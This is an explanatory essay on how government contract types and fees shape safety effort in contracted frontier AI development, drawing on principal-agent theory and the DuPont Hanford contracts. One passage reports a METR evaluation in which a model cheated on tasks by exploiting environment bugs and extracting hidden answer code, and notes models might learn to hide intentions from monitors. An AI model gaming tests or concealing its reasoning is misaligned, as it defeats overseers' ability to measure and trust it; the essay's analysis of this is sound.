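# Contract Types and Fees as Incentives for Safety in Contracted AI Development

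## How a government pays a company to develop technology

Governments often hire companies to develop technology that does not exist yet. They have done this for reactors, missiles and spacecraft, and some people now propose doing it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The contract sets how much the hired company, called the contractor, is paid and what the payment depends on, which might be the contractor's costs, the results it delivers, or an official's opinion of its work. The basis for payment affects how fast the contractor works, how freely it spends and how careful it is. When a technology could do serious damage, the contractor's care may matter more than the price. The United States has used such contracts in nuclear, defense and space work for some eighty years, and most of the vocabulary comes from its purchasing rules.

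### Cost, fee and overrun

Suppose a lab agrees to train and test a model for a government agency. The lab spends money on researchers, chips and electricity, plus a share of its overhead. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency pays back these costs if they are *allowable*, meaning reasonable in amount, attributable to the job, and not something the government refuses to cover, such as entertainment. Anything the agency pays beyond these costs is the *fee*, which is the lab's profit. A fixed-price contract has no separate fee. The agency pays a set price, and the lab keeps whatever it doesn't spend.

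Cost estimates for new technology are often too low. The amount by which the actual cost exceeds the estimate is called the overrun, and the main contract types differ most in who pays it.

Under a *cost-plus-fixed-fee* contract, the government pays for any cost overrun, and the contractor's fee does not change with actual cost. *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR, the rulebook for US federal purchasing), describes two forms of this contract. In the completion form, the contractor normally has to deliver a defined end product to collect the whole fee. In the term form, it has to supply a given level of effort for a given period, and it collects the fee if the government finds the work satisfactory. A lab that stops a training run halfway for safety reasons would be much better off under the term form, at least if its staff keep working on testing.

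A *cost-plus-incentive-fee* contract splits the overrun by formula. *Subpart 16.4*, the FAR's chapter on incentive contracts before the latest rewrite, lists the ingredients: a target cost, a target fee, a minimum and a maximum fee, and a rule for adjusting the fee between those limits. The rule usually turns on a *share ratio*. At 80/20 the government absorbs 80 cents of each dollar above the target cost, and the contractor loses the other 20 cents from its fee. Savings below the target go 80/20 as well. In symbols:

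fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

This holds until the fee reaches its minimum or maximum. Beyond that, the formula no longer applies and the contractor effectively receives a fixed fee.

Under a *cost-plus-award-fee* contract, the government again reimburses all allowable costs, but officials decide some or all of the fee after each period based on how they judge the contractor's performance. Under a *fixed-price milestone* contract, the two sides agree on a price at the start, and the contractor pays all costs above it. The government pays the price in parts as it accepts defined results, such as a trained model that passes a given set of tests.

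Suppose everyone expects a job to cost $1 billion, but it ends up costing $1.2 billion. In this hypothetical example, each contract offers $100 million of fee or profit if costs go to plan. The incentive-fee contract has an 80/20 share ratio and a minimum fee of $40 million. On the award-fee contract, the official grants half of a $100 million pool.

| Contract | Government pays | Contractor's profit or loss | Who bears the $200 million overrun |
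|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee | $1.30 billion | $100 million profit | The government |
| Cost-plus-incentive-fee | $1.26 billion | $60 million profit | The government $160 million, the contractor $40 million |
| Cost-plus-award-fee | $1.25 billion | $50 million profit | The government, less whatever fee the official withholds (here $50 million) |
| Fixed-price milestone | $1.10 billion | $100 million loss | The contractor |

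The bottom row makes the fixed price look better than it is. A company that expects a $200 million overrun will ask for more than $1.1 billion or decline to bid, and one that discovers the overrun after signing may ask for relief. The fee in the award-fee row could have been anywhere from zero to $100 million. On the rating scale in *Subpart 16.4*, "satisfactory" work earns at most half of the award-fee pool and unsatisfactory work earns nothing. Cost is part of the judgment, so a 20 percent overrun might well have earned the contractor the bottom grade.

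The cost-reimbursement rows also assume that the government agreed to keep paying. The estimate in such a contract acts as a ceiling, and a contractor that exceeds it without the contracting officer's approval does so at its own risk. The agency can therefore reconsider when costs reach $1 billion.

### What the buyer wants and cannot see

All of these contracts are subject to what economists call *moral hazard*, a term borrowed from insurance. The buyer cannot fully observe the contractor's effort, so the contractor may do less than it was hired to do, or something else. The standard complaint against cost reimbursement is a case of this problem, since a company has little reason to keep its bills down if the government pays all of them. President Trump's Executive Order 14402 of April 30, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in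 Federal Contracting* (2026), makes the same complaint. It says these contracts give "little incentive to control costs" and cites the roughly $120 billion that agencies committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal year 2024, though that figure is not an estimate of waste.

A government buying frontier AI would want more than cost discipline. It would also want speed, particularly if it believes a rival country is close behind, and safety effort, meaning work that makes an accident, a theft or a dangerous release less likely. It can judge speed from delivery dates and cost from the lab's accounts, but safety effort is much harder to see from outside. Paying for the parts of a job that are easy to measure tends to draw effort away from the rest, which economists call the multitask problem.

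The contract type determines how much of the cost of extra safety work the lab bears. Suppose the lab in the table is considering another $50 million of safety testing, which nobody has ordered but which the contract would accept as an allowable cost. The testing would cost the lab nothing under the fixed fee, $10 million under the 80/20 incentive fee, and the full $50 million under the fixed price. Under the award fee, the effect depends on the official, who might raise the lab's fee for thoroughness or lower it for spending. Cost reimbursement looks bad to a budget office because the contractor does not bear the cost of its spending, but this is an advantage when the spending is on safety.

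A fixed fee has limited appeal, though, because it removes a reason to skimp on testing without adding a reason to test, and the lab may have other reasons to hurry. Even when the government covers all costs, delay reduces what the lab earns per year. A $100 million fee comes to $50 million a year if the project takes two years, but about $33 million a year if it takes three. Delay also keeps researchers on the project when they could be working on a commercial product. These calculations leave out reputation, legal liability and the staff's principles, any of which could outweigh the fee.

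Safety effort in a frontier lab includes testing the model, during training and before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Staff also protect the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone who copies the file has the model. They monitor what the model does in use, including inside the company. They delay or stop work when the model reaches a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability that makes stated precautions or a halt mandatory.

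A contract could easily specify how often a lab must test its models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares how often the labs' own policies called for tests at the time. OpenAI's policy required a round at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold scale-up, these policies would require six, three and two rounds respectively. Security is harder for a lab to promise alone. The paper cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, private companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights.

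A reimbursement contract can cover testing, security and monitoring because their costs appear in a company's accounts as salaries, computing and equipment. But when a company pauses work, as labs did with some of theirs in 2026, it mostly loses time and revenue, which it cannot bill to the government.

### What US rules allow

*FAR Overhaul* limits which contract types in the table a US agency can use. The contracting officer must use a firm fixed price when the risk is minimal or can be predicted with acceptable certainty. A firm price suits work with clear specifications. The agency can use cost reimbursement only if it cannot define its requirements well enough for a fixed price or cannot estimate the cost accurately enough. Developing a frontier model seems to meet both conditions, since nobody can specify in advance everything the model will be able to do. Buying access to a finished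 model, by contrast, is a commercial purchase, for which the FAR rules out cost reimbursement.

Cost reimbursement requires administrative work from both the agency and the contractor. Someone above the contracting officer has to approve a written plan. The agency needs enough staff to monitor the work, and the contractor needs an accounting system that separates this contract's costs from its other costs. That separation could be awkward for a lab whose researchers use the same computing clusters for public and commercial models.

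An incentive contract may reward anything besides cost control only if it also contains a cost incentive or some other constraint on cost, so an agency cannot write a formula that pays for safety results and ignores what they cost. An agency can use an award fee when the work is too complex or uncertain for objective targets and the expected benefit justifies the expense of monitoring and evaluation. The criteria for the fee have to connect to cost, schedule and technical performance, so safety would presumably have to count as technical performance or be left out.

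Agencies have some room to combine these. An agency may add an award fee to a firm fixed price if the award depends only on factors other than cost, and the contract still counts as fixed-price. A milestone contract could therefore, in principle, include a separate safety award. The FAR also permits contract types that it does not describe, unless a statute or the regulation itself prohibits them.

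Section 3905 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41* bans the *cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost* contract, in which the fee grows with spending. On the job in the table, a 10 percent fee on actual cost would have paid the contractor $120 million instead of $100 million, so it would have earned $20 million more because of the overrun. The same section gives the agency a right to audit the contractor's books.

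Section 3905 also limits fixed fees. On experimental, developmental or research work, the fee may not exceed 15 percent of the contract's estimated cost. The limit is 6 percent of the project's estimated cost for architectural and engineering services on public works, and 10 percent of the contract's estimated cost for other work. The rewritten FAR keeps these ceilings, and a parallel statute sets the same ones for defense contracts. A research contract with an estimated cost of $1 billion can carry a fixed fee of at most $150 million. An overrun does not raise the fee, so if the work ends up costing $1.2 billion, a $150 million fee is 12.5 percent of the actual cost.

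The 15 and 10 percent fee limits are maximums, so the parties can agree on a lower fee or none (DuPont took a one-dollar fee for its wartime plutonium work). The limits apply only to cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The statute does not cap incentive fees or award fees, so an agency could offer a larger safety award if it can justify one. These rules bind US federal agencies. A group of governments that set up its own project would have to write its own rules or borrow some.

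### The 2026 preference for fixed prices

The order of preference among contract types changed in 2026 because of Executive Order 14402, not the general rewrite of the FAR that began in 2025. The older rules already leaned toward fixed prices, and *Subpart 16.4* preferred fixed-price incentive contracts whenever costs and requirements were reasonably certain. The executive order made fixed prices the starting point for federal purchasing as a whole. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), sent to agencies in June, provides a marked-up text to carry out the order. The text adds a sentence, absent from the rewrite as of early May, stating that fixed-price types are "the default and preferred contract types."

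An agency head must now approve a written justification before the agency uses most other types of contract above a certain value. The threshold is $100 million for the Defense Department, $35 million for NASA, $25 million for Homeland Security and $10 million for other agencies.

The exceptions matter more than the rule for frontier AI, because research and development contracts do not need the agency head's approval, and neither does pre-production development of a major system. The order also lists research as a case where cost reimbursement is appropriate. The conditions for using cost reimbursement are substantially unchanged. A contracting officer who wants a cost-plus contract for training a new model still has to explain the choice in writing, but does not need the agency head to approve it.

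The exception may not protect such a contract forever. Under the FAR, contracting officers should avoid extended use of cost-reimbursement contracts once experience gives a basis for firmer pricing. The cost of a lab's tenth training run could be very predictable even if the resulting model is much less so, and the instruction concerns only cost. If the contract then moved to a fixed price, every extra round of testing would reduce the lab's profit.

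The new text's legal basis was also provisional when it came out. It went online on July 1, according to *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Rhodes and colleagues asked agencies to adopt it by July 15 through class deviations, which let an agency depart from the codified regulation, and left formal rulemaking for later. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) lists the parts of the FAR in the June proposals, and Part 16, on contract types, is not among them. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, said two more packages would follow.

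The preference for fixed prices could also weaken again. Fox Rothschild's *History Doesn't Repeat Itself, But It Often Rhymes* (2026) reports that the Defense Department loosened an earlier fixed-price preference in 2022, after Congress recognized that fixed prices may not suit every purchase.

### Proposals for a centralized AI project

As of October 2026, no frontier lab is publicly known to develop its leading models as a contractor to a public project. The labs build them privately, with money from investors and customers. In 2024, however, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a public "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work.

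Hastings-Woodhouse takes the strongest version of the idea, a single AGI project under direct US government control, and asks how to make it less dangerous. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise. Her recommendations are considered opinion, based on interviews with experts, and have not been tested in practice. The project would set risk thresholds beyond which development must stop, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to block new training runs. Auditors and a separate risk team would check the work, and the risk team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.

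None of her seven safety features covers how to pay the companies. A project that employed all its researchers directly could ignore the question, but one that hired existing labs would need to set payment terms, even if the government forced the labs to take part. (Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act may allow the president to compel companies to accept defense contracts, though the extent of that power is disputed.) If the board ordered a halt, a company with a completion-form or milestone contract might not be paid until it finished the model.

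## Judging whether safety effort can be measured and paid for

How badly the multitask problem would affect an AI contract depends on how much speed and safety compete for the same people and computers, and on whether anyone outside the lab can measure the safety work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard theory of this problem and uses teaching as one example. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills, the teachers may spend less time on curiosity and writing, which the tests don't measure.

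### The multitask model

In the model, a buyer hires an agent who divides effort among several tasks. The agent bears the cost of that effort, and each extra unit costs more than the last. The buyer cannot see the effort. It has a noisy measure of performance on some tasks and no measure on others, and it pays a base amount plus a set rate per unit of measured performance. The agent dislikes risk and wants compensation if luck affects its pay, while the buyer cares only about the average outcome. The agent then chooses the mix of effort that leaves it best off.

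Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that a straight-line pay rule is efficient when the agent adjusts its effort continuously and can watch its results accumulate. They think the model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, which is shorter than most contracts to develop a technology.

Suppose the buyer can measure task 1 but not task 2. If the agent does some of both, the best rate of pay for task 1 is:

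rate = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what an extra unit of effort on each task is worth to the buyer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets more costly as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is the amount by which work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other. The agent's risk aversion is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure of task 1.

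When the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the term after the minus sign lowers the rate. The more the unmeasured task is worth, the less the buyer should pay for the measured one, even if the buyer can measure that task perfectly. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the buyer should pay more. An official therefore can't set a sensible bonus for speed without knowing what else the lab has to do.

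### A lab that divides its effort between speed and safety

A small version with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Let s be a lab's effort on speed and q its effort on safety. The cost of effort is s²/2 + q²/2 + 0.5sq, and the last term makes the two compete. The government pays b per unit of speed and cannot measure safety. The lab also has its own concern for safety, worth 1 to it per unit. It adds effort on each task until another unit would cost more than it brings in:

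b = s + 0.5q and 1 = q + 0.5s

Solving these two equations gives:

s = (b − 0.5)/0.75 and q = (1 − 0.5b)/0.75

At b = 1, the lab puts 0.67 into each. If the government doubles the speed payment to 2, speed triples to 2 and safety drops to zero. The lab cares about safety as much as before, but it is now so busy with speed that its first unit of safety work costs as much as that unit is worth to it. (The formulas hold for b between 0.5 and 2. Outside that range, one of the two efforts stays at zero.)

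Suppose a unit of speed and a unit of safety are each worth 2 to the government. If it cared only about speed, it would pay 2 per unit of speed. If it also cares about safety but can't measure it, the best payment under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, or half as much.

A lab that does not itself care about safety does no safety work at any level of b. Cutting the speed payment from 2 to 1 halves such a lab's speed, from 2 to 1, without increasing its safety effort. Weak pay for speed protects only the safety effort that a lab would make without being paid for it. This may be the theory's most important limit for anyone hiring an AI company.

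If the government has a noisy measure of safety, it can base part of the fee on that measure too. Noise does not change how the lab responds to a given rate, but it makes the fee depend partly on luck, and the lab will want compensation for that risk. The government should therefore pay a lower rate on a noisier measure. The table gives the best rates for the lab that has its own concern for safety. In the middle row, the lab's risk aversion multiplied by the noise in the safety measure equals 1.

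| Measure of safety | Pay per unit of speed | Pay per unit of safety | Speed effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Noisy | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Speed effort is the same in every row because the higher pay for speed offsets the tendency of safety pay to draw effort away from speed. In this example, a better measure of safety increases safety without reducing speed. Even a mediocre measure is useful if its errors are random. The model assumes that the lab cannot raise its score without doing the work.

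### When a flat fee is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the buyer should pay nothing extra for the measurable task. A homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house and can easily check whether the work ends on time, but cannot measure attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail. The contractor cares only about how much it works in total, not how it divides its effort between the two tasks, and it will do a certain amount of work without extra pay.

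On a flat wage, such a contractor is happy to split its effort as the homeowner asks. If it is offered any bonus for finishing on time, however small, it puts all its effort into that, and the job loses all its value. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

A fixed fee is what economists call a *low-powered incentive*, meaning pay that varies little with measured results. A lab is a less extreme case than the remodeling example, because its training engineers and security staff are not interchangeable. A small bonus for speed would therefore shift some effort away from safety work without ending it. Salaried researchers may well do careful work unprompted, but their employer has investors to satisfy and other work it could give them.

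Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue that a buyer should tie an agent's pay closely to output if the agent works with its own assets, since it already has a reason to look after them, but should pay a flat fee if the agent works with the buyer's assets. By this reasoning, a government would want a flatter fee if it owned the finished model than if it let the lab keep it. But the argument covers only the asset's value to its owner, and a dangerous model could harm many people who don't own it.

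### Paying for cost savings when quality is hard to verify

Rewarding a contractor for saving money can weaken safety, much as a bonus for speed can. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries*, study a regulated monopoly that chooses both how hard to work at cutting costs and how much quality to supply. Buyers learn the quality of some goods only by using them, so the regulator can't infer it from current sales. The regulator can then influence both cost-cutting and quality only through the share of the firm's costs that it reimburses. A firm that bears more of its costs has more reason to find real savings, but also more reason to save money by lowering quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom see this as part of the reason governments use cost-plus contracts for purchasing.

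If buyers can judge quality before they buy, the regulator can reward sales. A frontier model is closer to a product whose quality buyers can't judge in advance. They can see its speed on ordinary tasks in a demonstration, but a hidden tendency to misbehave may appear only after months of use, or never.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines whether a government should hire a contractor or do the work itself. Whoever runs the service can look for ways to cut its cost and improve its quality, and no contract can list these in advance. A private contractor can cut costs without approval and has no financial reason to count the harm to quality. A public employee needs approval and gets only part of the benefit, so the employee has less reason to look for savings or improvements. Contracting out does worse when cost cutting can do serious damage and innovation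 in quality matters little. The paper applies this to prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring less qualified guards.

In frontier AI, careless cost-cutting could be very harmful, but better safety techniques are also valuable, and private labs have been a major source of them.

### What field studies have found

As evidence for their theory, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics firms that could employ their own salespeople or use independent representatives. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was difficulty measuring each person's sales. They also cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 percent of extra sales while the managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither shows whether stronger incentive pay would have harmed the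 unmeasured work.

Experiments with teachers come closer to such a test, but their results conflict. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports on a trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools, 50 of which were randomly chosen for a program that offered teachers prizes based on test scores. Scores rose while the program ran, but the gains did not last. Teachers did not attend more often or assign more homework, but they held more test-preparation sessions, which is roughly what a critic of test-based pay would have predicted.

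Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found little distortion in a larger randomized trial in rural schools in Andhra Pradesh, India. After two years, pupils in schools with bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in math and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in subjects that carried no bonus. Reading and arithmetic probably help with other subjects, so the rewarded and unrewarded work may have supported each other.

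British family doctors showed a similar spillover after the government began to pay them for meeting quality targets. Sutton and colleagues (2008) used records from 315 practices between 2000 and 2006. Among the patient groups the scheme targeted, doctors' recording of useful health information that earned no payment rose by 10.9 percentage points. But recording a patient's alcohol consumption takes little time, and it isn't the same as treating the patient well.

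None of these studies involves a technology company or a rare catastrophe, but they suggest that an official should ask how closely the paid and unpaid work are linked, since the distortion does not always occur. A lab that finds bugs early may work both faster and more safely, but each day of a pause delays the project by about a day.

### Which safety work a contract can reward

Some safety work produces evidence that an official can check. A lab can document how many tests it ran, how much computing it used for them and how many people worked on security. An inspector can verify that the model weights are stored on isolated machines and that no single employee can copy them. A contract can require this work or pay for it directly.

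Candor and depth in safety testing are harder to measure. A lab that stops testing after its first reassuring result may file the same report as one that keeps testing for another month. The number of tests also doesn't measure how hard the testers tried to bring out a dangerous ability.

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, state this limit exactly and credit it to Hermalin and Katz. No payment based on results can induce an action if the agent could produce the same distribution of results more cheaply by other means. If a shallow investigation costs less than a deep one and leads to the same reports equally often, no bonus based on those reports can induce the agent to investigate deeply.

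In theory, a bonus can work if deep and shallow investigations produce different results. Suppose a deep investigation costs $2 million more than a shallow one and finds a serious flaw 30 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. A $10 million bonus for each confirmed flaw raises the expected reward by $2 million, just enough to cover the extra cost. But if the investigators work for the company that built the model, the company could also earn the bonus by building a model with more flaws.

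Even a score that seems objective can depend on a judgment about what to count. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and tried to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

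METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure is about the same as that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven full-time work weeks. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

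If a contract had promised a $50 million bonus for a model with a time horizon of at least 50 hours, the lab would have earned nothing under METR's usual scoring rule and the whole bonus under either of the others. If 50 hours had been a capability threshold that required a halt, the lab would have wanted the low figure. The parties could agree on a scoring rule before signing, but the score would still depend on how much cheating the evaluator caught. And METR was mainly measuring the model's capabilities, which are usually easier to measure than how carefully a company has looked for problems.

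A fee that rewarded a low number of reported incidents could do harm, because a lab could lower the count by monitoring its models less or training them to conceal what they do, as well as by making them safer. METR took some comfort from the misbehavior it saw, because the behavior was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and shared some of it. OpenAI had also refrained from training the model against its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

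### Using oversight in place of strong incentives

Low-powered incentives reduce the temptation to cut corners, but the main objection to them is that they also weaken effort and cost control. In *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a master's thesis by an Air Force contracting officer, Besser (2025) writes that weapons companies on cost-plus contracts may add features nobody needs, while those on fixed-price contracts may reduce quality to protect their margins. Besser still favors cost-plus contracts for early development, when nobody can price the technical risk, but he would add incentives for honest cost estimates.

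Ma and Mak (2015) show that cost reimbursement can leave some reason to economize. In their model of health care, an insurer reimburses providers' costs and publishes an index that combines quality with cost efficiency, which can induce providers to control costs. The index works through the consumers who see it, so it would help less when a government is a lab's only customer for the work. It also requires a usable measure of quality, which safety work often lacks.

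The usual reply to the objection is that the government must use direct oversight to secure the safety effort that the fee does not. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a buyer who cannot measure performance well should offer only weak financial incentives for it and also restrict what else the agent may do. Bans are often the easiest restrictions to enforce. An employer can forbid personal calls more easily than it can limit them to 2 percent of the working day. In an AI contract, the government could require named researchers to work only on its project, which would keep the lab from moving them to a commercial product. It could also forbid the lab from releasing a model until inspectors have approved it.

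The government could also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results favor giving the easily measured tasks to one agent on strong incentives and the rest to another on weak ones. One company could build the model while another tested it for a flat fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn, however, that some tasks cannot be separated. In AI development, the builder would still make many safety decisions during training. Where even a separate tester has no good measure, officials can set the fee after judging the work or offer the prospect of further contracts.

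Oversight is expensive and often weak. Besser notes that major weapons programs can run for decades, that officials move to other jobs, and that the contractor usually knows more than its monitors. Outside evaluators can be constrained even in a test lasting a few weeks. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. According to METR, an evaluator would need deep access to a lab's internal systems to check whether models are merely getting better at evading the lab's monitoring. A government that chose a flat fee would have to write that access into the contract and employ people who could use it.

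## Paying a token fee or none

A government can offer a flat fee so small that it is only a token. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar to build and run the plant at Hanford, Washington, that made the plutonium for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. A company with no profit at stake might take more care, and parts of the Hanford record support that idea. But DuPont's contract was unusual in several other ways, and the plant released a good deal of radioactivity.

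### The one-dollar contract

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, believed no company could do the job better than DuPont. DuPont did not want the job and accepted a fee of only one dollar, which the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* traces to the company's fear of being called a war profiteer. It had sold explosives in the First World War, and critics later called it a "merchant of death". Its executives also thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely.

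The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, written about nine months after DuPont accepted, describes at length the company's reluctance and inexperience. Scientists had by then made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plant was supposed to make a pound a day. The memorandum warns that the radiation inside each reactor would equal that of about 1,700 tons of radium, and that the failure of 15 badly placed cooling tubes might disable a reactor. A company hoping to win a profitable contract might have said less about these problems, though a written list of hazards also protected DuPont from blame.

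This was formally a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. Groves says in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), that DuPont wanted no fee at all and that the contract included the one-dollar fee "for purely legal reasons." The project cost about half a billion dollars, so even a 1 percent fee would have been about $5 million.

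DuPont gave up its profit, but the government reimbursed all of the company's costs, including a share of its general administrative expenses. DuPont could also keep its employees on company pay, which was 150 to 250 percent of what the government or a university paid for similar work.

The government also agreed to an *indemnity*, taking on liability for any damage the work caused. DuPont could not buy ordinary insurance without revealing the secret. Groves thought no group of insurers could have covered the work anyway, because nobody knew what injuries radiation might cause, how far they might spread or how many years later they might appear. The government set up a fund, under DuPont's control, for claims that did not result from a major catastrophe. At DuPont's request, President Roosevelt initialed a letter explaining the arrangement.

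DuPont gave up any patents from the work but insisted on complete control of the project, which left the University of Chicago physicists who had developed the process in a supporting role. Some of them still doubted the company's motives even though it had forgone profit. Eugene Wigner, who led the Chicago group designing the production reactors, accused DuPont of trying to monopolize the new industry.

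The contract let DuPont leave nine months after the war ended. The company stayed a few months longer, turned down a plea from the Secretary of War, and handed the plant to General Electric by September 1946.

According to Groves, the government paid DuPont the whole dollar soon after Japan's surrender. Because the contract's stated term had not yet run out, government auditors disallowed part of the payment and asked for 33 cents back. TIME, however, reported in 1950 that DuPont had received its dollar only the month before.

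TIME was covering DuPont's second one-dollar contract, which had the same terms as the one for Hanford. DuPont was to build reactors for hydrogen bomb materials at what became the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina. The company was again reluctant, partly because the government had filed three antitrust suits against it. Crawford Greenewalt, who had managed much of the Hanford design work and was now DuPont's president, asked for full responsibility for the reactors and a letter from President Truman confirming that they mattered to national security. DuPont later reproduced the letter in its publicity. DuPont ran the plant until 1989.

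### What other contractors received

Several other organizations did weapons work in this period without taking a profit. The University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and charged only its costs and overhead, though nonprofit operators did collect fees in later decades. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, took over the Sandia weapons laboratory in 1949 and also charged only its costs.

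General Electric asked for more at Hanford. It wanted full recovery of its costs, protection against liability, and the right to leave if Congress passed an atomic energy law it considered unacceptable. The government also agreed to fund the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory in Schenectady, New York, which General Electric would run. Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951) reports a five-year extension that covered both Hanford and Knolls. Knolls later designed reactors for the Navy, and General Electric sold a nuclear power plant to a Michigan utility. To a company that wanted a future in nuclear power, the laboratory may have been worth more than any fee the government was likely to pay.

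Dow Chemical had a more ordinary paid contract at Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs. Dow received a fixed fee of $330,000 for July 1952 to June 1953. That fee had to cover Dow's head-office overhead as well as its profit, whereas the government reimbursed DuPont's overhead separately. The gap between the two companies' profits was therefore smaller than the gap between their fees.

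Dow's $330,000 fee and DuPont's one-dollar fee were both fixed, so neither gave the contractor a direct reason to economize or to skimp on safety work. The size of the fee does affect whether a company wants the job and how much it fears losing it. A token fee removes the pressure to hurry that a large fixed fee creates, but it leaves the government with nothing to withhold after an accident.

### DuPont's caution as a builder

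The best-known example of DuPont's caution is the spare tubes in B Reactor, the first of the three wartime reactors at Hanford. The tubes ran through a large block of graphite and held uranium fuel, with cooling water flowing around the fuel. The 1943 memorandum describes about 1,500 tubes per reactor. Greenewalt insisted on several hundred more, although the Chicago physicists objected that such margins only caused delay. DuPont built B Reactor with 2,004 tubes.

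B Reactor started up in September 1944. As operators raised its power to 9 megawatts, the chain reaction faded and then stopped. Neutrons sustain a reactor's chain reaction by splitting uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. One by-product of the splitting turns into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. The xenon had built up until too few neutrons remained to keep the reaction going.

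Adding fuel supplied more neutrons, so DuPont gradually loaded more tubes over the following months, after fitting some 400 of the spares with water connections. The reactor reached its design power of 250 megawatts in February 1945 with 2,002 tubes loaded. The planners had some warning of the problem. According to the memorandum, by-products might "poison" the reaction, so the reactor needed reactivity to spare.

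But the spare tubes are weak evidence about safety, because the shutdown hurt nobody and the tubes served only to restore production. DuPont's choice of site for an earlier, smaller reactor is better evidence. The original plan put it in Argonne Forest, about 20 miles west of downtown Chicago, where 8,750 people lived within five miles. A physicist advised DuPont that an accident that vaporized the fuel could spread lethal radiation over that distance. DuPont moved the reactor to Tennessee, even though the director of the Chicago laboratory considered Argonne safe. The move left nine months instead of eleven to learn from the pilot plant before Hanford opened.

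DuPont also wanted to avoid blame. Greenewalt did not want the company to operate the Tennessee reactor, because of the hazard and the liability. If DuPont's staff could train there under Chicago's responsibility, he wrote, "we get what we want and duck liability."

DuPont cut costs at Savannah River while working for a one-dollar fee, although cost reimbursement is usually criticized for encouraging waste. It tested ways of treating the cooling water and found that raw river water with occasional chlorine worked better than expensively filtered water. It then dropped four planned treatment plants, which saved the government money without earning DuPont anything.

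### Releases and waste at Hanford

DuPont was less careful with some of the radioactivity that Hanford released in normal operation. Workers had to store uranium from the reactors while the shortest-lived by-products decayed. Dissolving the uranium in acid to extract the plutonium then released radioactive gases, including iodine. The 1943 memorandum calls for two months of storage, but the Manhattan District's history of the plant (1946) records that the storage time rose from 35 to 60 days in 1945. For a time, then, DuPont had been waiting little more than half as long as planned.

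The difference matters because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so fuel stored for 35 days contains nearly nine times as much of it as fuel stored for 60. The shorter wait delivered the plutonium 25 days sooner, which was presumably the reason for it. DuPont's one-dollar fee at the time did not prevent the shorter wait.

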